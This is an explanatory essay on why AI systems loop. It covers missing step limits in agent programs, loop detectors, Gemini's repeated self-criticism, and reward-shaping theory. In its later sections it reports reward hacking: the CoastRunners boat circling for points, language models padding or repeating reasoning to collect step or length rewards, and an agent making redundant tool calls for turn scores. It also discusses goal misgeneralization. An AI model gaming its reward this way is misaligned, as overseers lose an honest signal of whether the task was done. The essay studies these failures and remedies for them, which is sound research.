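The program can also get stuck when the model calls some other tool first, because it then adds nothing to the conversation and resends it unchanged. With greedy decoding, the system is then at a fixed point, but with sampling it gets out once the model happens to produce a different kind of reply.

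When the model does ask for web searches, the conversation grows, and the model has to process all of it again in each round. If it starts at $c$ tokens and grows by $g$ tokens per round, the total over $n$ rounds is

$$nc + g\,\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

If an agent's input starts at 2,000 tokens and grows by 1,000 each round, it processes 350,000 input tokens over 25 rounds and 1,325,000 over 50, so doubling the number of rounds nearly quadruples the total.

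Another of the paper's examples is a virtual assistant that NVIDIA published. When the model returns an empty reply, the program adds the message "Respond with a real output." and retries without limit. This resembles a corrective oscillation, but the set point (a usable reply) is in the program, not the model. The program detects the error correctly each time, but its correction may never work.

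### Searching 6,549 projects for missing limits

Hou and colleagues built IAL-Scan, a tool that looks for this fault in code without running it. It makes a graph of which steps can lead to which others, including connections that exist only inside an agent framework (a library that supplies the standard parts of an agent). It then looks for cycles that include costly steps and checks whether a limit covers the whole cycle.

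A turn limit doesn't guarantee that an agent program will stop if an outer loop can restart the agent indefinitely. Suppose an agent may take at most 20 turns, but an outer loop restarts it until a checker approves the result. The total number of turns has no maximum because the number of restarts has none.

The researchers ran the tool on 6,549 Python projects. The graph analysis found 340 candidates in 264 projects, and a language model narrowed these to 74 reports. The researchers confirmed 68 of them, in 47 projects, by reading the code, which shows that the loops could run without limit but not whether they ever have. In the other six, the tool had missed a limit, such as a framework's default of three iterations. The most common faults were retries without a limit (17), tool-call loops like Bisheng's (16) and conversations between agents with no cap on turns (14).

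Of the tool's 74 reports, 68 were correct, a precision of 91.9 percent. Precision doesn't measure how many faults the tool missed, so the researchers also ran two other AI-based methods and checked 239 places that only those methods had flagged. Seven were real faults. The researchers ran this comparison only on the 264 projects where their tool had already found a candidate, so it could not reveal faults missed in the other 6,285. The language-model filter was also inconsistent, keeping only 64 and 60 of the 68 confirmed failures in two repeat runs. The count of 47 affected projects is therefore a minimum.

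The method also can't detect an agent that makes no progress in a program with proper limits, and Hou and colleagues exclude such cases. When Gemini 3 alternated between the pages for Bawal and Rewari, it was running in a program with a 30-step limit, so the program did not have this fault. A model can get into a loop with or without a limit, but a missing limit affects how long the loop can last.

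### Limits and loop detectors

The simplest guard is a limit on the number of steps, which most major agent frameworks offer. A budget limits tokens, money or time, which controls spending better when each step costs more than the last. Both guarantee that the program ends, but they can also stop an agent that is slow rather than stuck. For example, a limit of 50,000 steps would have ended Gemini 2.5 Pro's first run of Pokémon Blue before it succeeded.

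Loop detectors try to stop only the agents that are stuck. According to *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026), OpenHands, a platform for software agents, flags an agent as stuck when the same action returns the same result four times in a row. An agent can easily get past such a rule by accident. For example, an agent might keep searching a website for a refund deadline that isn't there, and if the site puts a new session number in every link, the rule might not flag the agent because the results would differ each time.

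| Step | Call | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search for "refund deadline" | Link to the returns page |
| 2 | Open the returns page, session 81 | No deadline |
| 3 | Search for "deadline for refunds" | Link to the returns page |
| 4 | Open the returns page, session 82 | No deadline |
| 5 | Search for "last day for a refund" | Link to the returns page |
| 6 | Open the returns page, session 83 | No deadline |

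The agent is cycling between two actions, but it never makes the same call twice or uses the same tool twice in a row. A looser rule would catch this cycle but might also stop an agent that searches and then opens a useful new page each time.

| What the detector looks for | Stuck agent | Agent finding new pages |
|---|---|---|
| The same call with the same arguments | No alarm | No alarm |
| The same tool three times in a row | No alarm | No alarm |
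| The same sequence of tools, whatever the arguments | Alarm | False alarm |
| The same page text as before | Alarm | No alarm |

The last rule, which checks for an unchanged state, works best here because it tests what the action achieved. *Unsupervised Cycle Detection in Agentic Applications* (2025) combines the last two rules by first finding a repeated sequence of calls, then confirming the loop by checking whether the outputs are similar in meaning.

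Comparing results can also go wrong. A page with a clock on it looks new every time, even when the agent is stuck reloading it. An agent waiting for a long calculation keeps getting the same answer, "still running", but it is right to keep asking.

*CANDID* (2026), a system for agents that operate a computer through its screen, uses a fixed rule to pick out repeated actions. A language model then judges from the task, the screenshot and the recent steps whether the agent is making progress. If it finds none, the program itself blocks the repeated action. This matters because a model can recognize a loop and still stay in it, as Claude Opus 4.5 did on the "Beri" page.

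A program can also limit how often an agent revises a conclusion. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (Jha, Arora and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that diagnoses failures in computer systems by labeling each component as healthy, as the origin of the fault or as a symptom of a fault elsewhere. A new label for one component can change its neighbors' labels, and those changes can reverse the first one. If a label flips too many times, the program sets it permanently to "defer", meaning that the evidence is inconclusive. Jha and colleagues call this damping, though the rule stops the flips completely instead of making them smaller, and it leaves that component without a diagnosis.

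### Repetition in successful runs

Jha and colleagues also examined more conventional agents on the same kind of task, using a standard list of failure types. One type is step repetition, in which an agent repeats a step it has already carried out. Agents using Gemini 3 Flash did this in 71 percent of successful runs and 59 percent of failed ones.

A rule that stopped a run at its first repeated step would therefore do more harm than good. If three-quarters of runs would succeed without the rule, which is roughly this model's score, then out of 100 runs the rule would stop about 53 that were going to succeed and 15 that were going to fail.

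Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail Using IT-Bench and MAST*, report that Kimi K2 repeated steps in more than 90 percent of its successful runs. They explain that an engineer may need to check the same measurement several times to see whether a repair has worked.

This is a good reason to repeat a step in general, but it probably doesn't explain these results. The runs appear to be the same ones that Jha and colleagues analyzed, in which the agents worked from saved records of past incidents, so reading a measurement again would return the same number. Jha and colleagues also found that most repeated tool calls were failed calls that the agent sent again without correcting them. The repeated calls may therefore have been mostly useless, but many of these runs still succeeded.

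Chen and colleagues found a clearer link between loops and failure by using a stricter definition of a loop. They count a step as a loop only if the agent repeats an earlier call with the same arguments and gets the same result. Across six Qwen and Gemini models, an average of 59.5 percent of runs with a loop failed, compared with 33.4 percent of runs without one. As in the Wikipedia game, harder tasks may cause both loops and failures.

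### When the program removes the record

The software around a model can also cause loops by deleting information the agent needs. Many programs summarize older steps to keep the context short, as the Pokémon harnesses did. In Chen and colleagues' main tests, the small model Qwen3-8B looped in 29.0 percent of tasks when it had its full history and in 57.3 percent when the program summarized that history.

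They tested the cause directly with 300 histories, keeping the record of the agent's most recent completed call in one version and removing it in the other. The agent repeated that call 3.3 percent of the time with the record and 48.8 percent of the time without it. Repeating the call is reasonable for a model without the record, since nothing in its context shows that it has already made the call.

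The model also looped with its full history, so missing records don't explain every loop. In a quarter of the summarized runs, it repeated a call whose exact text was still in its context.

Blocking repeated calls did little to stop the agent from proposing them. Chen and colleagues tested a program that refused exact duplicates and returned the earlier result instead. Qwen3-8B still proposed a call it had already made in 71.3 percent of tasks, compared with 69.8 percent without the block, and its success rate stayed at about 25 percent. The repetition rates count tasks with at least one such proposal, so they don't show whether the agent tried something different after a refusal.

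Their own method, DeLoop, trains the model on the agent's past runs. For each looping action, it finds the first later action that broke the loop and trains the model to prefer that action in the same situation. The share of tasks with loops fell from 57.3 to 6.1 percent, and the average number of steps fell from 15 to under 5. The success rate hardly changed, so this model had mostly been looping on tasks it couldn't solve anyway. The success rate of a larger model, Qwen3-32B, did rise, from 37.7 to 44.8 percent.

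### Gemini's repeated self-criticism

Business Insider's *Google says it's working on a fix for Gemini's self-loathing* (2025) describes two loops in the widely used product that attracted public attention in the summer of 2025. In June, a user shared screenshots in which Gemini wrote that it was quitting and that the code was cursed. In July, another user reported that Gemini had become trapped in a loop, calling itself a disgrace to its profession, its family, its species and then "all possible and impossible universes".

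The second user had left Gemini working on a compiler in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, according to Windows Central's *Google’s Gemini AI had a full-on meltdown while coding*. The model repeatedly failed to fix a bug, and its comments became more desperate. It eventually wrote "I am a disgrace" 86 times.

The episode seems to have had two stages. At first, the model was trying to repair the program, which fits the *lost control* reading. The long list at the end looks more like self-reinforcement, because each line repeats the same opening words and does nothing to repair the program. The OpenThinker3 student changed in a similar way when its failed attempts at a math problem turned into copying. But the only evidence here is the published text, so this explanation of the mechanism is a guess.

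On August 7, Logan Kilpatrick, a product manager at Google, called the Gemini problem an "annoying infinite looping bug" that the company was working to fix. A Google DeepMind spokesperson later told Ars Technica, as quoted by Windows Central, that the bug affected less than 1 percent of Gemini traffic. The spokesperson said Google had already released updates to address it and was still working on a fix.

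Neither statement explained the cause or what the updates changed. TechRadar's *Google Gemini has started spiraling into infinite loops of self-loathing* also noted the lack of detail. "Bug" could refer to the model's training, how Google's software selected tokens, or the program that kept the agent running. A limit on output or failed attempts would have shortened the episode in each case, but it wouldn't have fixed the compiler.

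Later research suggests that training contributed to the tone. Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026), in *Gemma Needs Help*, gave models tasks and repeatedly told them that their answers were wrong. Gemini models and Gemma, Google's family of open models, often expressed strong distress, while models from other companies rarely did. Instruction training increased these expressions in Gemma but reduced them in two other model families. Further training on 280 pairs of calm and distressed answers cut the share of highly frustrated responses from 35 to 0.3 percent.

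Soligo and colleagues could apply this training only to Gemma, whose weights are public, and they measured frustration rather than repetition. Their results make it plausible that Gemini's self-criticism came from its training, but they don't explain why Gemini repeated the same sentence 86 times.

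## A racing boat and a bicycle that circle for reward

A loop can also be what training rewarded. The best-known example comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game in which OpenAI trained an agent by reinforcement learning. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (OpenAI, 2016) explains that the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and doesn't directly reward progress around the course, though most people think the goal is to finish the race quickly and ahead of the other boats. OpenAI trained the agent on the score, assuming it would reflect the goal of finishing the race.

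The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets, timing its movement to hit them just as they reappeared. It kept catching fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track. It still scored about 20 percent more on average than human players, and more than anyone can score by completing the course normally.

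### The bicycle

The same thing had happened to a simulated bicycle 18 years earlier. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) wanted an agent to keep the bicycle upright and ride it to a goal. An agent that acts at random rarely reaches a distant goal, so it gets little reward to learn from. The usual remedy is *reward shaping*, which adds smaller rewards along the way.

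Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quote an account of the first experiments with a bicycle-riding agent. The researchers rewarded the agent for driving toward the goal but didn't punish it for driving away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 meters around the starting point.

In each lap of a circle with a 20-meter radius, the bicycle gets about 40 meters closer to a distant goal and then 40 meters farther away. The reward counted only the movement toward the goal, so the bicycle gained reward on every lap.

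### Why circling can be worth more than finishing

Suppose an agent moves along a line. It earns 1 for a step toward the goal, 0 for a step away and a prize of 10 for arriving. Reinforcement learning usually discounts later rewards, and here each step of delay multiplies a reward by $\gamma = 0.99$. An agent that steps forward and back forever earns 1 on every other step, which is worth

$$1 + \gamma^2 + \gamma^4 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-\gamma^2} = \frac{1}{0.0199} \approx 50$$

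An agent one step from the goal can finish now and collect 1 + 10 = 11, or it can step back and start going back and forth, which is worth 0.99 × 50.25 ≈ 49.7. Finishing is the better choice only if the prize, here 10, is more than about 48.7.

The plan that earns the most reward is to go nearly all the way to the goal and then move back and forth next to it, because every step straight toward the goal is rewarded. The real bicycle circled its starting point. If its reward worked like this one, the agent had found a way to earn reward, but not the maximum.

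### Rewards that cancel around a loop

The obvious repair is to charge as much for moving away as the agent earns for moving closer. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved a general version of this. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, which might be higher for states nearer the goal. The extra reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ is then

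$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Without discounting ($\gamma = 1$), the extra reward is just the change in potential. It works like height on a walk. A hiker who returns to the starting point has gone down exactly as far as up, whatever the route. Around a loop through three states, the sum is

$$[\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)] + [\Phi(s_3)-\Phi(s_2)] + [\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_3)] = 0$$

In Klassen's example, every step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and each step toward the goal adds a bonus of 3. A step forward and a step back give a total of 3 − 1 − 1 = 1, so an agent with unlimited time can collect more than 100 by repeating them without ever reaching the goal. If the bonus is instead the change in a potential that rises by 3 with each step toward the goal, the step back also subtracts 3. The round trip then totals −2, the same as without bonuses.

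With discounting, a single lap doesn't cancel exactly, because later rewards count for less. But most terms still cancel over the whole path. After $n$ steps from $s_0$, the extra rewards add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} \gamma^t \big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^n\,\Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The first term shrinks to zero if the agent circles forever and the potential stays bounded, and it is zero if the agent finishes at a goal whose potential is zero. In both cases, the extra rewards total $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on where the agent started. They shift the value of every plan from that state by the same amount, so they don't change which plan is best.

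In the example on the line, let the potential be minus the number of steps to the goal. For an agent starting one step from the goal, the extra rewards then total 1 under any plan. Finishing is still worth 11, but going back and forth forever is now worth 1 instead of 49.7, so finishing is better by 10, the value of the prize.

Ng and colleagues also proved that this form is necessary, in the sense that any other kind of added reward may make a worse plan optimal unless one knows more about the environment. (Multiplying all rewards by a positive number is harmless.)

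DeepMind (2020) describes the boat as an example of the same mistake: a shaping reward for hitting targets changed the best policy from racing to circling. The points for reappearing targets can't be differences in a potential, because after each lap the boat and the targets are back where they were, but the agent has gained points.

However, OpenAI doesn't mention a separate reward for finishing. If the score was the whole reward, circling would still have been the best policy after adding a potential. The theorem guarantees that hints added this way don't change which policy is best, so they can't fix a reward that was wrong from the start. OpenAI suggests learning from human demonstrations or feedback instead, and thinks a very small amount of feedback might have stopped the circling.

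### Language models that learned to pad their answers

Reinforcement learning has produced similar behavior in language models. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen models on math problems. In one setup, the model received a reward for a correct answer, and a second model judged each reasoning step and added a score of up to 1 for it. Even useless steps got positive scores.

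When asked to continue a simple number sequence, the trained model wrote steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Solve", then steps that contained just a word or an emoji. It collected a total reward of 146.42, which takes more than 140 steps. The 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 25 percent of test problems before training and 11 percent early in this training. It reached 31 percent when only correct answers earned a reward.

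One of the paper's remedies cancels terms the way a potential does. Each step earns its own score minus the score of the next step, so the total equals the first step's score and extra steps no longer add to it. This lacks the full guarantee of Ng and colleagues, because the total still depends on the first step, which the model writes. Combined with a cap on step scores, the remedy brought accuracy to slightly above 31 percent.

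In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) instead value an answer by its worst step, so adding steps can't raise its value. They also found that training could collapse within five updates when the checking program accepted long, highly repetitive answers as correct.

A clear case from 2025 involves a reward for length. Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, wanted Llama-3.1-8B to think longer about math problems it was less likely to solve. A correct answer earned between 1 and 2 points, with more for shorter ones. A wrong answer of $L$ tokens earned

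$$-5\left(1 + \cos\frac{\pi L}{L_{\max}}\right)$$

where the limit $L_{\max}$ was 14,336 tokens. A wrong answer a quarter of the way to the limit cost about 8.5 points, and one three-quarters of the way cost about 1.5. An answer that hit the limit cost the full 10.

With enough training, the model lengthened its reasoning on hard questions by repeating itself. It also wrote "alternatively" less often, which the researchers interpreted as trying fewer approaches. The reward favored longer reasoning, and repetition is an easy way to produce it because language models readily repeat themselves even without a reward. In a second run, the researchers added a small penalty for every token in a repeated 40-token sequence. The model's reasoning was shorter in that run, and its test scores were higher.

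*Gazal-R1* describes a medical model that earned a length-based reward by repeating phrases, until its developers added a similar penalty. By contrast, *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025) reports that a model trained on math repeated itself a lot at first, mostly by stacking answer boxes, but stopped after 15 training steps even though length still earned a reward. In story writing, *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) reports that training on rubric scores raised a measure of repetition from 11.51 to 13.58, while its own method lowered it to 7.52.

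Agents can learn to repeat actions in much the same way. Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model to edit movie trailers. The agent earned a reward for the finished edit, and a Gemini model also scored each turn. At first, the turn scores improved the agent's use of tools and encouraged it to look at the footage. Later, the scores kept rising while the agent made more redundant tool calls and completed fewer tasks.

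When the researchers phased out the turn scores between updates 20 and 30 of 50, the agent kept the early gains. Its average result was 0.447, compared with 0.413 for an agent that had only ever earned a reward for the finished edit. Redundant calls aren't necessarily identical, so they are weaker evidence of a loop than the boat's circle. *Lean4AgenticRL* (Wang, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) describes how an exact loop could arise. If a judge rewards repeated attempts to fix a bug, an agent can earn that reward by running the same test command several times. The training therefore penalizes consecutive repetition.

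### What the four tests would show

If the boat's goal is to hit targets for points, the four tests give clear predictions, but few of the results are known.

| Test | Prediction for the boat | Known results |
|---|---|---|
| Block the repeated action by closing off the lagoon | Looks for targets elsewhere | None reported |
| Change what is rewarded, then retrain | Races once finishing pays more | None reported for the boat; in language models, penalizing repetition or removing turn scores reduced the problem |
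| Nudge the state | Returns to the targets from its new position | It kept scoring despite fires and crashes, but nobody imposed these as a test |
| Place the boat just before the finish line | Turns back toward the targets | None reported |

The boat went on collecting the same targets after each crash, which also fits the working definition of a limit cycle.

The bicycle provides a partial result for the second test. It circled in Randløv and Alstrøm's first experiments, and they later solved the problem of riding to a goal. The language-model results are stronger because they compare runs with different rewards. However, Yeo and colleagues compared two separate training runs, and Zhao and colleagues may have removed the turn scores before the agent had learned to rely on redundant calls. These experiments show that the reward contributed to the behavior, but not what a model that has already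 learned to loop would do if the reward changed.

### Whether the boat has a goal or a habit

A trained agent chooses its actions by a rule called a policy. Once training ends, the policy usually stays fixed and receives no reward, so it may be wrong to say that the boat circles *for* points. Training may have made certain turns more likely because points followed them, leaving the boat with a set of reflexes such as steering left at a certain rock. The reward would then explain why the loop exists, but the finished policy would have no goal.

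The objection applies less fully to the bicycle. Randløv and Alstrøm used a version of Sarsa, an algorithm that estimates how much future reward each action will bring in each situation, so their agent did store expected rewards. But these estimates reflect only that a turn has led to high reward, not why. If circling no longer brought reward, its estimates would stay high until further training changed them.

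Training can produce habits. *RAGEN* (2025) trained language-model agents on tasks including a simple game of choosing between options with uncertain rewards. The agents reasoned about the options in varied ways early in training, but later their responses became repetitive and their performance eventually collapsed. The paper calls this an "Echo Trap" and suggests that training had reinforced reasoning templates that earned rewards locally. A template that persists while performance falls looks more like a habit than the pursuit of reward.

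The boat's timing and its recovery from crashes suggest something more flexible than a fixed sequence of turns. But reflexive responses to what is on the screen could produce both, especially if the boat crashed often during training.

Moving the three targets to a new part of the lagoon, without retraining, would be a better test. If the boat traced its old circle through empty water, the *no goal* reading would fit the finished policy. If it steered to the targets in their new places, that would be coherent off-target behavior, even if nothing inside the policy represented the score. The goal might still be the targets and not the points. One could check this by leaving the targets on the screen but no longer awarding points for them. A fixed policy that can't see the score would keep hitting them.

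## Comparing the cases: lost control or another objective

The racing boat is the best candidate for a system that loops because it is pursuing another goal. Most of the other loops have simpler explanations, although they differ in what repeats and what sustains the repetition.

| Case | What feeds back | What sustains the loop | Best-supported reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sentences | Each new token joins the context | Self-reinforcement | No goal |
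| Reasoning models | The chain of thought | A hard next step and an easy way back, later copying | Lost control, then no goal |
| Corrected answers | The rejected answers | A false belief or a memorized answer | Lost control |
| Rewriting and conversations | The whole output becomes the next input | Steps that are easy to undo, or a small lean that each turn amplifies | No goal for paraphrases, unclear for conversations |
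| Wikipedia game | The current page and the list of visited pages | The same information supports the same click | Lost control |
| Pokémon | Notes, goals and summaries | False statements that each summary copies | Lost control |
| Agent programs | Replies and tool results | No effective limit, or missing records | A fault in the program; the model inside may fit any reading |
| Boat and bicycle | The new position after each action | Behavior that training rewarded | Another goal, or a rewarded habit |

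Researchers rarely set out to run the four tests, so most of the results below come from experiments with other aims or from accidents during a run. A dash means there is no known result.

| Case | Block the action | Change the reward | Nudge the state | Bring about the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sentences | Strong penalties can produce broken text | Penalizing repetition made it rarer | Same loop or a different one | — |
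| Reasoning models | — | — | Told to conclude, most runs in statement loops finished | One model moved on after fixing its error |
| Corrected answers | With a silent tool, the model tried other routes | — | 48 came back despite the model's own objections | One model mostly stopped at the right answer, another went back to 48 |
| Rewriting and conversations | Paraphrases came back after three steps instead of two | Olmo's endings changed with its training | Paraphrase cycles mostly survived small edits | — |
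| Wikipedia game | Models still reached the target | — | Gemini 3 returned to the same pages after its own detours | Uninformative, because the game ends there |
| Pokémon | Gemini tried other ways out of a trap | — | — | Gemini played on once past the guard |
| Agent programs | A small model kept proposing refused calls | Training against loops made them rare | Deleting a record made repeats far more common | — |
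| Boat and bicycle | — | The bicycle later rode to a goal | The boat kept scoring after crashes | — |

Blocking the action separates the cases best. Gemini, trapped on a slope in Pokémon, tried one way out after another, whereas Qwen3-8B proposed repeated calls about as often when the program refused them as when it allowed them. Nudging the state is the least useful test, because paraphrases, Wikipedia players and the boat all tend to return to their loops, even though a different reading fits each of them.

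### Wrong goals and failing abilities

An agent may fail because it lacks an ability or because it uses its abilities to pursue another objective. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) distinguished these failures in CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of each level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right.

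When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. It still got past the enemies and obstacles, so its abilities had carried over to the new levels but the intended goal had not. They call this *goal misgeneralization*. If the agent dies or gets stuck before reaching either the coin or the end, they count it as a failure of capability.

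When the agent ran to the end, it may have been heading for the wall where the coin used to be, or just moving right. To find out, the researchers made the wall permeable. The agent ran through it all 114 times, so "move right" describes its behavior better. This test is similar to bringing about a system's supposed target to see whether the system stops there. However, the agent's critic, the component that estimates future reward, gave its highest value to the position just before the wall. A system's internal estimates can therefore suggest a different goal from the one its actions suggest.

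More varied training largely fixed the problem. Placing the coin randomly in just 2 percent of the training levels made the agent much more likely to go for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeats the experiment and finds that training with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to handle other positions.

CoinRun and the boat race both fit the *another goal* reading, but only the boat's designers could have fixed the problem by correcting the reward. They had rewarded the wrong thing, and the boat scored very well on it. In CoinRun, the coin was the right thing to reward, and the agent scored badly once the coin moved.

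Langosco and colleagues suggest that, in reinforcement learning, capabilities roughly correspond to understanding how the environment works, and goals to the reward function. By that standard, Gemini's search for the TEA was a capability failure, since the model was wrong about what the guard would accept. Most of the other loops also look like capability failures, because the agent got stuck. But calling an agent stuck assumes that it was trying to do something else, which is what the tests are supposed to establish.

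### Errors that vary between runs

One might expect a system with another goal to fail in the same way every time, and a system that has lost control to fail differently from run to run. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, turned a version of this idea into a measurement. They ran each model at least 30 times on the same question and split its error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

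Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much its answers differ between runs. *Error-incoherence* is the total variance over a set of questions divided by the total error. It is zero if the model makes the same mistakes every time and one if its mistakes have no consistent direction.

The models were Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025. They answered multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, fixed bugs in real software from the SWE-bench benchmark, and answered questions about their own attitudes to things like being modified. The researchers also trained small transformers to imitate an optimizer, a procedure that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical function.

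In all these settings, errors became less consistent as the models reasoned longer or took more actions. Harder questions lead to longer reasoning, so difficulty could explain this. The researchers therefore split the answers to each question at the median reasoning length. The longer half had clearly higher error-incoherence, although accuracy was about the same.

This still doesn't show that long reasoning causes the inconsistency. A question may simply allow long arguments to reach more different answers than short ones. Giving models a larger reasoning budget also made most of them slightly more consistent, whereas we would expect them to become less consistent if length alone were the cause.

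The effect of model size was mixed. Among Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, the errors of larger models were more consistent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. In the optimizer task, bias fell faster than variance as models grew, so variance made up a growing share of the error.

### Objections and replies

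The forum user RobertM argues in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* that this measure has little to do with incoherence in the ordinary sense. A broken model that gives the same answer to every question would count as perfectly coherent. A very accurate model could count as highly incoherent if its few errors varied, and it could still have a harmful goal.

Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of *The Hot Mess of AI*, accepted the point about the broken model. He thought the accurate model would still be reassuring, because any wrong goal it pursued would change from run to run. Another author reply in the comments on the same post suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The paper now uses "error-incoherence", but the abstract in its ICLR 2026 listing still uses "incoherence".

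They also disagreed about whether larger models are more coherent. RobertM wrote that in most experiments, larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones. Sohl-Dickstein replied that two of the three main comparisons showed the opposite. But one of those two was a survey in which people ranked the intelligence and coherence of AI models, animals, people and organizations, and the other was the optimizer task. The evidence from ordinary language models is weaker, and Hägele and colleagues describe the relationship between size and coherence as inconsistent in their revised blog post.

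The most important disagreement for loops is about ability. In the optimizer task, small models had a large bias because they couldn't follow the right path. RobertM objected that this differs from being disposed to go somewhere else. Sohl-Dickstein found the distinction confusing, because a lack of ability can produce a consistent tendency. The cause of a consistent error may not matter much for predicting what a system will do, but it does matter for deciding whether a looping system has another goal.

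Hägele and colleagues argue that language models are dynamical systems, and that almost none of the possible dynamical systems optimize a fixed objective. RobertM responds with a reply written by Claude Opus 4.5, which points out that almost none of them write grammatical English either, yet training produces systems that do. Sohl-Dickstein agrees and says the argument was meant to show that any such property takes work to train in.

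### What error-incoherence gives for a loop

Suppose an agent scores 1 if it passes a test and 0 if it fails. On each run, it has a probability $p$ of getting into a loop and failing, and otherwise it passes. Its average score is $1-p$, so

$$\text{bias}^2 = p^2, \qquad \text{variance} = p(1-p), \qquad \text{error} = p$$

Error-incoherence is therefore $1-p$.

| Runs that loop | Error | Bias squared | Variance | Error-incoherence |
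|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.0 |

The same loop counts as mostly random error when it is rare and as entirely systematic error when it happens every time. For a single test like this, error-incoherence equals the success rate. A boat that always circles for points and a program that always resends the same failed request would both have an error-incoherence of zero, even though the program may have no goal.

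With several tests, error-incoherence adds information that the average error doesn't give. An agent that fails each of two tests half the time has an error-incoherence of 0.5. If it always fails one and always passes the other, its average error is the same, but its error-incoherence is zero. The difference shows that its failures are concentrated on one test, but not why it fails that test.

SWE-bench scoring also hides differences between loops. An agent that reaches the limit of 250 messages gets the same score as if it had changed nothing, so thirty runs that each got stuck in a different way would all get the same score. Similarly, in the optimizer task, small models lost track of the right path and stagnated, which lowered their variance and made their errors look more systematic.

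### Describing a loop as an agent or a device

More direct approaches test whether a goal helps explain what a system does. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two descriptions of the same behavior. A *device* follows a rule that links what it observes to what it does, such as "turn right at a wall". An *agent* has a goal and usually takes the best action for reaching it.

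Let $M_d$ be the probability that the device descriptions, averaged together, give to the observed actions, and let $M_g$ be the same for the agent descriptions. If both types are equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behavior}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}$$

The researchers tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four colored balloons. The device rules could use only the type of square in front of the triangle and its last move. The agent descriptions had four possible goals, one for each balloon. In the results below, a lower number means a better prediction, and a difference of one changes the odds by a factor of about 2.7.

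| Behavior | Device ($-\ln M_d$) | Agent ($-\ln M_g$) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Following the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Going straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Reaching a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Probably a device (92%) |

The odds are more than 200 million to one that the circling triangle is a device. But circling was not among the four possible goals, so the method could only test whether the triangle was trying to reach a balloon. The choice of allowed goals mattered in another experiment, where a triangle headed for one balloon and then turned toward another. It counted as an agent only when the agent descriptions allowed a change of goal. Otherwise, the device description fitted better.

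For the boat, one would add the goal of hitting as many targets as possible. That description is short, while a rule listing the right steering for every situation would be long. Orseau and colleagues make the same point about the go-playing program AlphaGo. A list of its network's weights is enormous, but "it wants to win" is short. The boat would therefore probably count as an agent, even if its policy is all reflexes. A text loop would count as a device, because "write the last sentence again" predicts it almost perfectly.

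The verdict could also change from agent to device during a run. The triangle that took 66 steps still counted as an agent, so clumsiness alone doesn't rule out a goal. But every extra lap between the same two Wikipedia pages includes clicks that bring the player no closer to the target and that a simple rule easily predicts. After enough laps, the device description would fit better, even if the player was still trying to reach the target.

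Langosco and colleagues used this method to make their distinction precise. In a small grid, a policy that reliably went to the goal's old location had a 99.99 percent probability of being an agent, while a policy that had memorized one route, and got stuck when it started elsewhere, had a probability of about 7 percent. They note that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in large environments.

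### Whether the system would adapt

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object that the agent-or-device method considers only what a system actually does. A rock may happen to be the right size to block a pipe, but it would be the same size if the pipe were wider. They define agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently.

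Their example is a mouse in the middle of three squares, choosing whether to go left or right. The floor is icy, so it moves the way it chose 75 percent of the time and slips the other way 25 percent of the time. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 90 percent. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability

$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.7$$

and if it chooses left, with probability 0.3. Now suppose the ice gets worse and the mouse slips 75 percent of the time. Choosing left now gives the 0.7 chance. A mouse that is after the cheese, and has had time to learn about the ice, should switch to left. If it just has a habit of going right, it won't.

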